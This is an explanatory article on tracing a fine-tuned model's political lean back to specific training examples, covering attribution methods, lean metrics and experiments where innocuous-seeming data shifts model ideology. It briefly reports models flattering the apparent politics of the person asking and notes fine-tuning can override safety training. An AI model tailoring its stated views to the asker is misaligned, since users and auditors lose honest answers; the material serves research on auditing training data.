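# Tracing a Model's Political Leanings Back to Specific Training Examples

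## What it means to trace a political leaning to training examples

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. It grew out of statistics, where people wanted to know how far one unusual data point could shift a fitted line. In language models, the behaviour can be a factual answer, a toxic remark or an unintended political leaning.

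A company might fine-tune a model, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. It buys 50,000 questions with written answers from three suppliers, A, B and C. The new model follows instructions better than the old one, but its answers to questions about taxes and policing are noticeably further to the right. The contracts never mentioned politics, and the company wants to know which examples caused the shift.

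The case is invented but realistic. Alpaca, one of the first public chat-style fine-tuning datasets, held 52,000 examples, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which also describes how developers buy data from outside vendors in weekly batches. Changing only the training text can also shift a model's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B became relatively more receptive to right-wing users after further training on political articles from Grokipedia, but not after training on matched articles from Wikipedia.

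### The vocabulary of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for the next word. A training example is one piece of text the model learns from; in the company's case, it is one question with its answer. The loss measures how badly the model predicted that text, and is low when the model gave high probability to the words that followed. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, shifts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

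Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given answers. As Lambert explains, developers usually leave the question out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it. A slanted question with an even-handed reply therefore trains the model to reply even-handedly to slanted questions. Someone skimming the data for loaded language could easily miss this.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version, known as DPO, in which each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is larger when the model ranks the two the wrong way round. In DPO, the training example is the whole pair, so pairs of left-of-centre answers can push a model to the right if the annotators kept preferring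 the less left-wing answer in each pair.

LoRA reduces the computation needed for either kind of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer numbers to train. This saving matters because the direct way to check an attribution is to train the model again.

Training also involves chance. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run. In LoRA fine-tuning, these typically include the starting values of some of the added matrices and the order of the training examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

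### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose an analyst at the company picks out one answer from supplier B, an argument for lower taxes, and says that examples like this one caused the model's political leaning. The analyst might mean at least four things.

The weakest link between a training example and a political leaning is that the example is political in content. Anyone can check this by reading the example, but content is a poor guide to cause. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on a broad mixture of data and found, among other new habits, a liberal lean in its answers. When they fine-tuned the same starting model on coding problems only, the liberal lean appeared again. Coding problems have little to do with politics, so an auditor who searched the data for political passages would have missed the cause. Their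 best guess, which they say needs more work, is that the lean was already present after mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on selected data such as mathematics, code and instructions) as part of an assistant-like persona, and that almost any assistant-style data brings out that persona.

The analyst might instead mean that the example resembles what the model now writes. A search tool can establish this, and it can be useful to know. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such evidence "corroborative" and points out that it does not depend on the model. A document can support an answer regardless of which model wrote the answer or whether that model trained on the document. A newspaper column that none of the three suppliers sold could match what the model writes about policing better than anything in the 50,000. Some developers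 are careful to make this distinction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to that of its output, under the label "Similarity not causation".

Another claim is that the model would have answered differently if the example had not been in the training data. This is the causal claim that attribution aims at. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the task as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or gave it a different weight. The claim is difficult to settle because it concerns a model nobody has trained, so reading the example or the answer is not enough.

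Finally, the analyst might mean that supplier B is to blame. Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describes the aim as apportioning "credit (and blame)" among training examples. But B's answers may have shifted the model's leaning even though B wrote them exactly as the company's instructions required. Blame depends on what the contract asked for, what the supplier knew and what the company checked, none of which can be calculated from the model's weights. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) urges caution even about using attribution scores to pay contributors or to assess copyright infringement. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and present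 only the one that supports the desired claim, and a company that wants its money back from B would have a motive to do this.

### One example and a thousand

The causal claim has an exact form. Let *D* be the full training set and *s(D)* the lean score of the model trained on it, a number that places the model's answers between a left and a right endpoint. The leave-one-out effect of an example *z* is then

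*s(D)* − *s(D without z)*

and it is positive if the example pushed the model to the right. For a set of examples *G*, the group effect is

*s(D)* − *s(D without G)*

with all of *G* removed at once. Both are counterfactual effects: they compare the model as trained with the model that would have resulted without certain examples.

Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly takes one training run on the full data and one more for each example, so the company would need 50,001 runs. At an hour each, that is nearly six years on one machine. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls the direct computation infeasible at the scale of large language models, and researchers who attempt it work at a much smaller scale. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 examples on the small model GPT-2, repeating the measurements over 50 seeds.

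Cost is not the only trouble. Leave-one-out effects can be perfectly accurate and still miss what the company wants to know, because training data repeats itself. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 answers make roughly the same point, that tax cuts pay for themselves. Suppose also that the rightward shift they cause depends on how many of them, *k*, are in the data, following the made-up rule

shift = 20 × *k* / (*k* + 10)

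on a lean scale from −100 to 100. The first few examples do most of the work and the later ones add little.

| Examples left in the data | Rightward shift | Shift lost by removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.80 | none |
| 999 | 19.80 | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 19.61 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 18.18 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 19.80 |

Each example alone has a negligible effect of 0.0002 points, and all thousand leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.2 points. The group effect is 19.8 points, about a hundred times as much. The middle rows show a bigger problem for anyone hoping to clean the data, since a method that correctly found 900 of the 1,000 examples would remove less than a tenth of the shift.

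Real models need not level off as neatly as this toy rule, but the pattern is familiar. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes a possible cluster of points in which removing one barely changes the model but removing all of them changes it a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a coherent group's total effect is often larger than the sum of its members' individual effects. Individual scores can still help compare groups. Koh and colleagues summed estimated individual effects on simple classifiers, over groups of up to a quarter of the data, and found that the sums were mostly too small but ranked the groups in nearly the right order.

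A company can also test whole suppliers instead of individual examples. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the Chinese data trade, describes model developers who check suppliers one at a time by ablation, comparing results with and without each supplier's data, and permanently drop the bad ones. With three suppliers, this takes only four training runs. But this test can also miss an effect when suppliers provide redundant data. Suppose supplier A wrote 600 of the thousand tax answers and supplier B wrote 400. Under the toy rule, removing A's answers lowers the shift by 0.29 points and removing B's lowers it by 0.13, so each supplier appears to have little effect. Only a run without either supplier's data reveals that together they account for the 19.8 points, so the company has to test combinations as well.

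### What would count as a reliable answer

Most attribution methods estimate these effects with less retraining, or substitute a measure that takes less compute. To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple formula that predicts the output from which examples were present. Influence functions use the gradients of a finished model and the curvature of its loss to estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more or less. TracIn and similar methods compare an example's gradient with the gradient of the behaviour at checkpoints saved during training. Probes and concept directions score an example by the internal activity it produces in the model, measured along a direction that represents the trait. A judge, usually another language model, can also read each example and grade it.

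More elaborate attribution methods do not reliably outperform simpler ones. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution on language models, found that no single method dominated and that simpler baselines were competitive. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* collects comparisons in which BM25, an old keyword-search formula, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

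So the company needs a way to tell a good answer from one that only looks impressive. At a minimum, removing the examples a method flags should change the model more than removing the same number at random. This comparison matters because random removal can also change the model's behaviour. Rosser and Lee built a test mixture of 6,000 risky financial answers, which teach a model to misbehave well beyond finance, and 6,000 harmless ones. Deleting a random half of the mixture cut the rate of misbehaviour from 18.7% to 13.9%. Someone who had deleted a flagged half and seen the same drop might have wrongly credited the method. For the liberal lean in their main experiment, removing flagged examples generally did no better than removing random ones.

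The answer should also hold when the model is retrained with a different random seed. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, observe that existing methods can rate an example as critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues from repeated LoRA runs that any claimed effect should be compared with the variation between runs on identical data. Until someone has measured that variation, a difference between two models may be due to the seed alone. In the case of the thousand tax answers, if lean scores vary by about one point from seed to seed, two runs are enough to show a group effect of 19.8 points. To estimate one example's effect of 0.0002 points to within half its size, the company would need some 200 million runs with the example and as many without it. Using the same seeds for both sets of runs, as the *LoRIF*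 experiment did, reduces the noise, but the gap between two runs and 400 million is enormous. The attribution scores are also noisy, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers commonly run a method several times and average the results.

Randomness also means that the company could be asking either of two questions. The first is why the model it has already built leans right. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses this question by predicting how one specific model would have turned out on different data with the random choices held fixed. The second is which data to leave out next time, when the seed will be different. That depends on how removing data shifts the distribution of models that training could produce, which is how *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) frames the problem. An example can have a large effect on the existing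 model and almost none on average, so if the company drops a supplier based on the answer to the first question, the next model may still lean right.

Last, the flagged examples have to explain a trait, not just one sentence. Many methods start from one output, say "Lower taxes let families keep more of what they earn", and look for the examples that made it more likely. *Concept Influence* (2026) cautions that working from a single output favours examples that share its wording. The company could end up with examples about families and earnings, some of them arguing for higher taxes. A leaning is a pattern across many questions, so the flagged examples should also explain the model's answers when the company asks about policing or rewords its question about taxes.

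## Turning a political leaning into a quantity that can be attributed

An attribution method can only explain a change in a single number, so researchers must first reduce a pattern across many answers to one. They do this by choosing a target function, a rule that takes the trained model and returns that number, before scoring any training examples. The same 50,000 examples can rank very differently under different target functions.

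Methods that retrain the model on subsets of the data can use any number as the target, even a grade from a human reader. Influence functions, TracIn and related methods use the gradient of the target, so the target must be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly as the weights change. *Concept Influence* states this requirement and gives the total loss over a set of test answers as one such target.

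### From one answer to matched pairs

The simplest target is the loss on one partisan answer, such as "Taxes on high incomes should be lower". This loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's words. Only the last of these seven words indicates a political side, which helps explain why attribution based on a single output gives higher scores to examples that share its wording.

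An experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows that the format of a test question can mislead attribution methods. The researchers taught a model invented facts. For every document that taught a fact, they added another that copied the format of the test question but had irrelevant content. With these distractors in the data, the gradient-based method TRAK found almost none of the documents that had taught the fact, and EK-FAC, an approximate influence function, found fewer than it did without them.

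Averaging the log-probability over many right-wing answers reduces the effect of each answer's wording, but not the effect of traits they share, such as being short and opinionated. The average isn't a left-right scale either. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) compared how well ten models predicted the texts of different party families. Nearly every model predicted social democratic texts best and all of them predicted nationalist texts worst, but conservative texts were easier to predict than those of socialists and other left parties. Longer texts were also easier to predict per character, so Lerner and Yvon had to match text lengths across parties. For each model, the scores of the original and chat versions correlated at 0.99, which suggests that the average log-probability would miss much of what fine-tuning changes.

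A better target compares two answers to the same question. For survey questions *x*₁ to *xₙ*, each with a right-wing answer *rᵢ* and a left-wing answer *lᵢ*, the contrastive target is

*f* = (1/*n*) Σ [ log *p*(*rᵢ* | *xᵢ*) − log *p*(*lᵢ* | *xᵢ*) ]

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer. It is positive when the model favours the right-wing answers. Here it is for three items before and after fine-tuning, with invented numbers and natural logarithms.

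| Item | Log-probability of right answer | Log-probability of left answer | Right minus left | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on high incomes | −9.0 → −6.5 | −8.0 → −7.0 | −1.0 → +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Police budgets | −10.0 → −8.0 | −9.4 → −8.2 | −0.6 → +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Immigration | −8.5 → −7.0 | −8.1 → −6.1 | −0.4 → −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Average | −9.17 → −7.17 | −8.50 → −7.10 | −0.67 → −0.07 | +0.60 |

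The right-wing answers gained 2.0 on average, but the left-wing answers also gained 1.4, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the model to answer survey questions in short, flat statements. The political shift is the difference, 0.6, which multiplies the odds of the right-wing answer over the left-wing one by about 1.8. The model has moved right but still slightly favours the left-wing answers.

The same subtraction works on individual training examples, because an example's effect on the difference equals its effect on the right-wing answer minus its effect on the left-wing one. Suppose one example explains how tax brackets work and raises the log-probability of the right-wing tax answer by 0.30 and of the left-wing one by 0.28. Another argues that high taxes drive away investment, and it raises the log-probability of the right-wing answer by 0.12 and lowers that of the left-wing one by 0.06.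 Measured by the right-wing answer alone, the tax-bracket example ranks far higher. Subtracting the two effects gives it a score of 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the investment argument.

This kind of target comes from work on factual errors. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) planted false place names in the training data of a small summarisation model, for instance by replacing "London" with "Belfast" in summaries. They then searched for these examples by comparing the model's wrong summaries with corrected versions. On a measure of retrieval accuracy where 100 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.6, their full method scored 96.4 for the London–Belfast swap, but only 17.7 without the contrast. Plain TracIn scored 2.1, and 86.8 with the contrast and a classifier trained on the scores. Their explanation is that making a wrong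 answer less likely doesn't guarantee the right one, since the model can write many other things instead.

A contrasting answer is harder to choose for politics, because a right-wing answer has many left-wing counterparts, whereas "London" is the only correction for "Belfast". The contrast is not always needed, though. In *Under the Influence*, it was essential for two of four grammatical patterns, but the correct sentence alone did about as well for the other two.

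Even after matching, if the two tax answers differ only in "lower" and "higher", the contrast may pick up examples that use "lower" about temperatures or prices. The company can counter this by choosing items so that the right-wing answer contains "lower" about as often as "higher". For example, it can include both taxes, where the right-wing answer is "lower", and police budgets, where it is "higher".

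The contrast helps, too, when the model is almost certain of its answer. For a one-word answer with probability *p*, the derivation in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* implies that

gradient of log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

When the model gives an answer probability *p* = 0.99, the gradient of log *p* is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds, so items the model answers confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient of an average log-probability. The contrast is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the opposite answer. If the opposite answer takes all the remaining probability, the contrast equals the log-odds, and its gradient is not shrunk in this way.

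### Internal directions and judges

A target can also come from inside the model. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, uses a direction that earlier work found in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with the help of 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The partisan score is

*s* = *h* · *w*

where *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer, written as a list of 4,096 numbers, and *w* is the direction that best separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The score is differentiable and separates the tweets well: a random Republican tweet scores above a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

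A model's projection score can differ from the opinions it expresses. Tam gave the model 84 prompts, some on contested issues and some on matters like cooking a steak. Their average score was 0.169, which is on the Republican side and about twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080), yet the model's responses were all balanced. The zero point found on tweets evidently doesn't apply to other kinds of text, so an auditor could at most compare scores on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

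Most people who ask about a model's politics care about what it writes, and a judge model can grade that directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as left (−1) or right (+1), and the lean score is the average of these labels. For finer grading, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) creates two reference answers, one written under left-wing instructions and the other under right-wing instructions. A judge checks that the two are distinguishable and that neither is openly advocating.

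A judge's score on a written answer has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the wording and the score unchanged, until further changes alter a word and the score jumps. The expected score over all the answers a model might give does change smoothly with the weights. One can estimate its gradient by sampling answers and weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its score, though the estimate is noisy. The contrastive target simplifies this method by using two fixed answers, scored +1 and −1.

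Models used to judge political content make mistakes, and they make more on some topics than on others. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) had a model match written answers to the options of political questionnaires, and it agreed with his own reading 93% of the time. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) tested a classifier on the stances of documents and found that its precision ranged from 85% on environmental protection to 69% on law and order. A company concerned about its model's views on policing would therefore be using such a classifier on the topic where it is least precise.

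### What the Political Compass Test picks up

Many studies skip these choices and give the model a ready-made questionnaire. The most popular, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and produces an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined what affects those scores in four open models with four to eight billion weights each.

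They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on eight datasets, two for each of four tasks. Each pair had a neutral control and a political dataset: film reviews and news articles, general chat and political conversations, mathematics and political questions and answers, and summaries of scientific papers and summaries of political news. They then gave the test to every original and fine-tuned model, using ten prompts and eight combinations of text-generation settings. This should have produced 2,880 results, but they got 2,693 because some fine-tuned models couldn't answer every question, which voided the whole test.

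The generation settings made little difference. In an analysis that included both the prompt and fine-tuning, the prompt had a significant effect on both scores in all four models. Fine-tuning did too, except on Falcon's economic score. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on the prompt, so testing with a single prompt could exaggerate or hide it.

Four models, four tasks and two scores give 32 comparisons each for neutral and political data. Going by the reported shares, even the neutral data, used as a control, shifted the score significantly in 26 comparisons, compared with 24 for political data. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the scores change whatever the fine-tuning data contains.

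That is a little too strong, because their detailed results show differences in size and direction. General chat moved Mistral's social score by 2.10 points, while political conversations moved it by 0.54 in the opposite direction. Summaries of scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.28 points, compared with 2.36 for political news. But it's hard to say that political content caused these differences, because the paired datasets also differ in style and each model had only one training run per dataset. The check on random seeds covered one dataset, and its reported scores measure the quality of the summaries, not their politics.

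The company therefore needs to compare its model with a control model, not just with the model before fine-tuning. The control should be fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same amount of neutral data in a similar format, and the company should average both models' results over many prompts. The shift to explain is *f*(company's model) − *f*(control model). If the control had gained 0.4 in the three-item example, only 0.2 of the 0.6 would be left to trace to anything particular about the suppliers' data. A neutral control can acquire a lean, as Rosser and Lee's coding-only model did, so the company has to measure the control's shift instead of assuming it is zero.

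### Changes that only look political

Even with a control, the score can change for reasons other than the model's politics, such as the asker's apparent politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 strongly partisan survey questions to six leading models. By default, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed in one sentence to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Fine-tuning that makes a model more eager to please could therefore change its measured politics under one prompt but not another. Models can also tend to agree with any statement, which distorts scores in agree/disagree formats. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) recodes items so that the scale always points in the same political direction, and also checks free-text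 answers. Recoding alone doesn't fix the problem if most of the statements are right-wing, because a more agreeable model will still score further right.

A change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in its political leaning. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gives 30 left-wing and 10 right-wing answers to the rest. If refusals count as zero, its lean is −0.2. If fine-tuning then stops the refusals but the answers keep the same three-to-one split, the lean becomes −0.5. Leaving refusals out gives −0.5 both times, but the two averages then cover different questions. It is safest to report the refusal rate separately and compare lean on questions the model answered both times. This matters in practice because refusals and other invalid responses averaged 11% across the 24 chat models Rozado tested and reached 33% for GPT-4.

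A single axis also hides changes on individual issues. In the three-item example, the model went right on taxes and policing and left on immigration, and the average of 0.6 describes none of them. An example that pushed taxes right and immigration left by equal amounts would score zero. Chen's (2026) *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* compares models and parties in a two-dimensional space. Measured bias also depends on the choice of questions, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found when it gave the same models an abstract Swiss election questionnaire and real referendum proposals. A separate target for each issue takes more computation, but it shows the company which part of the shift it is tracing.

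The hardest problem is that the contrast between two answers' probabilities may not reflect what the model usually writes. After fine-tuning, the two tax answers in the example have log-probabilities of −6.5 and −7.0, so together they account for about 0.24% of the probability across all possible responses. The contrast can shift from left to right while the other 99.76% still goes to responses that survey both sides. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a GPT model wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of 107 Swedish political issues.

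Multiple-choice questions limit the possible answers, but the option letter to which a model gives the highest probability can still differ from the option it chooses in its written reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch in *My Answer is C*. On opinion questions, the two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much but not all of the mismatch. These models are old, and the larger one did far better, so the figures are not an estimate for current models, but they are a reason to measure the mismatch in one.

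Free-text replies need interpretation too. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) traced some disagreements between prompting methods to replies that avoided taking a stance or addressed a side issue, and concluded that such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the model's position is unstable. The company can test its target by fine-tuning several models on different data and checking whether the contrast rises and falls with the judge's grades of the models' free-text answers. If it doesn't, the attribution scores may be accurate for the contrast but be of little use in explaining the answers that worried the company.

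## Which training examples shift a model's politics

To test whether an attribution method finds the right examples, researchers need cases where they already know which examples shifted the model. They partly know this when they choose the fine-tuning data themselves. If training on 200 chosen answers moves a model's lean score one way, and training on opposite answers to the same questions moves it the other way, something in those answers caused the shift. These experiments show only the effect of the whole dataset, because they didn't measure what each answer contributed. They still show what kinds of data an attribution method must be able to find.

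### Openly partisan text

The early experiments used openly political text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small, older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing collections of news articles and Reddit posts. Left-wing text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass Test, and right-wing text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but the largest they single out, from training on left-wing Reddit posts, took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. In his study of political questionnaires, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into a "LeftWingGPT" on writing from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and a "RightWingGPT" on writing from magazines such as *National Review*, and each scored on its intended side.

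Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, used posts from Truth Social, a conservative social network, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. They had a larger model discard posts without a usable political message and write an instruction that each remaining post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples, and fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on either set with LoRA moved it towards the intended side. Training on text without the instructions worked much less well, so the effect of a sentence depends partly on whether the training data presents it as an answer.

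Agiza and colleagues also built preference pairs for DPO. In one right-wing pair, the question is how to make sure sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one cross-checks outlets such as the *New York Times* and the BBC. The rejected answer also contributes to the political shift, because DPO trains the model away from it. The measurements are limited, though, because GPT-4 scored the models' replies to only five prompts, two of which were identical.

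### Two encyclopedias

Truth Social and Reddit differ in much more than politics, so these experiments can't separate the effect of political slant from the effects of subject and style. Comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, at least holds the subjects fixed. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* used the 52,304 political articles that exist in both and trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each version, for a single pass through about 165 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

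They then measured whose arguments the model accepts, rather than the views it states when asked. Other models played users with assigned political orientations and argued with Qwen for five turns about statements from the Political Compass Test. Left-wing and right-wing users each defended both sides of every statement, so that agreement with a position would not be mistaken for agreement with a type of user. The table gives the adjusted difference, in percentage points, between how often the model ended up accepting left-wing users' arguments and how often it ended up accepting right-wing users' arguments.

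| Model | Before training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Neither figure in the last column differs reliably from zero, so Grokipedia made the models roughly even-handed between the two kinds of user rather than clearly favourable to the right.

The Wikipedia column serves as the control. Grokipedia narrowed the larger model's gap by 14.2 points, but Wikipedia alone narrowed it by 5.7. The difference between the encyclopedias accounts for the remaining 8.5 points, which could come from tone or choice of facts as well as slant. All the runs used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. It also doesn't show whether the effect is spread across all 52,304 articles or comes from a few hundred of them.

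### Two hundred economics answers

The text discussed so far was about politics, but in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied the effect of text about a narrower subject. They wrote 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one three times, as an economist who stresses government failures, as one who stresses market failures, and in the balanced manner of a textbook. Their instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The answers are dry and defensible, and all passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data.

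They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it open questions on ten other topics, including criminal justice, health and personal relationships. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (right) to 100 (left). The original GPT-4.1 averaged 58. The fine-tuned models' answers shifted on topics absent from the training data, which Graham and colleagues call "ideological generalisation". They repeated the experiment with several other datasets, and the table gives the average shift over the ten topics for most of them.

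| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | 20 right |
| Economics, balanced | 200 | 5 right |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | 20 left |
| Right-leaning economics in a chat assistant's tone | 200 | 13 right |
| Left-leaning economics in a chat assistant's tone | 200 | 16 left |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | 13 right |
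| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | 15 left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 15 left |
| Musical taste: country | 100 | 22 right |
| Musical taste: pop, indie and hip-hop | 100 | 15 left |
| Think-tank explainers, right-leaning | 147 | 7 right |
| Think-tank explainers, left-leaning | 92 | 11 left |
| Right-leaning economics plus generic answers | 400 | 2 right |
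| Left-leaning economics plus generic answers | 400 | 10 left |

After training on right-leaning economics answers, the model's replies about criminal justice moved 32 points to the right and its replies about consumer preferences moved 18. Replies to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, moved by only 2 points. Judges from three other model families gave almost the same pattern. A test without a judge also showed the shift. When asked to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, the original model chose the left-wing one 70% of the time, compared with 42% after training on right-leaning economics and 86% after training on left-leaning economics. (A first version of this test always listed the right-wing option first, which exaggerated the shift to the right by about 40%.) Accuracy on school mathematics problems changed by no more than one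 percentage point for any of these datasets that were tested, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the political shift.

The business and workplace rows are the worrying ones for a company buying data, because they resemble data that people buy. The 50 workplace answers cover topics like office attendance and exit interviews. They have a visible slant, but a reviewer would probably attribute it to human resources rather than politics.

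On a German voting-advice questionnaire, GPT-4.1 originally agreed most with the Greens. After training on 100 short country-music answers about songs and artists, it agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, at 89%. Six other models frequently gave the music answers a neutral score for political lean, so a search for political content would miss many of the examples. However, the answers reflect more than musical taste. One about music for children recommends lyrics "that aren't filthy", and the researchers had chosen the preferences to suggest a conservative and a progressive persona. Another pair of music datasets, which contrasted a classical-music snob with a champion of popular taste, had a less consistent effect. The snob's answers moved the model only about 3 points to the right on average, and moved it to the left on the environment.

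Wording matters as well as content. When Graham and colleagues had the economics answers rewritten in a friendlier tone with every argument kept, the average shift to the right fell from 20 points to 13. On the forced-choice test, however, the friendlier version moved the model further. Their food-safety data shows the effect of wording more clearly. Two datasets gave the same accurate advice, so an auditor who checked only the claims would have passed both. The one in a scientific tone made the model's answers about health slightly more rigorous, while the one in the style of a wellness magazine moved them 48 points towards credulity on a 100-point scale.

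### Balanced answers and neutral filler

The balanced economics answers were meant as a control, but they also moved the model to the right, on some measures by more than the right-leaning answers did. GPT-4.1's economic score on the Political Compass Test started at −8.38 and rose to −4.00 after training on right-leaning economics and −3.50 after balanced economics. Graham and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. By the judge's scores, Gemma moved 3.9 points to the right after the right-leaning answers, 6.0 to the right after the balanced ones, and 8.7 to the left after the left-leaning ones. Subtracting the control, as the company should, would here leave the right-leaning data with no rightward effect. On Gemma's forced-choice test, however, right-leaning economics had the larger effect, reducing left-wing choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 6.5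 for balanced economics.

This is probably because both models start left of centre, at about 58. Training such a model on an answer at 50 makes it more likely to write answers at 50, which moves it to the right. An example's effect therefore depends on the model's political position as well as the example's. An auditor who ignores examples labelled neutral could miss part of the cause.

Neutral examples can also reduce a political shift. In the last two rows of the table, the researchers mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 answers to everyday and coding questions, written by the original GPT-4.1. The shift to the right nearly vanished, with only two of the ten topics still showing a significant change. The shift to the left halved but remained significant on all ten. Removing the 200 generic answers from the right-leaning mixture would raise the shift from 2 points to 20, so those answers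 have a group effect of about 18 points to the left. Part of this effect may come from the amount of training, since the mixture is twice as long. If supplier A sold the company harmless coding answers and supplier B sold slanted ones, dropping A could make the model more slanted.

The think-tank rows show that the effect doesn't require text written by a model. These sets contain published explainers, copied word for word, from organisations such as the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Economic Policy Institute on the left. They are the most openly political data in the table, yet they moved the model less than the economics answers did. Graham and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of these effects, because the think-tank sets differ from the others in length and topic. Still, nothing here suggests that the most political examples are the most influential.

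### Reading an example and training on it

Graham and colleagues tested whether the model would respond the same way if it only read the examples instead of being trained on them. They put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt and told it to carry the same style and values over to all topics. On economics questions this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, shifting answers 21 points to the right (compared with 26 for fine-tuning) and 17 points to the left (compared with 24). On the ten other topics, left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted answers to the left by about 15 points, compared with 20 for fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples shifted them to the right by only about 1 point, compared with 20, and on criminal justice they moved the answers to the left.

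Graham and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy way to predict which direction fine-tuning will move a model. In these results, the prediction holds for left-leaning economics but not for right-leaning economics, which is the kind the company would worry about. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can override a model's safety training but prompting cannot.

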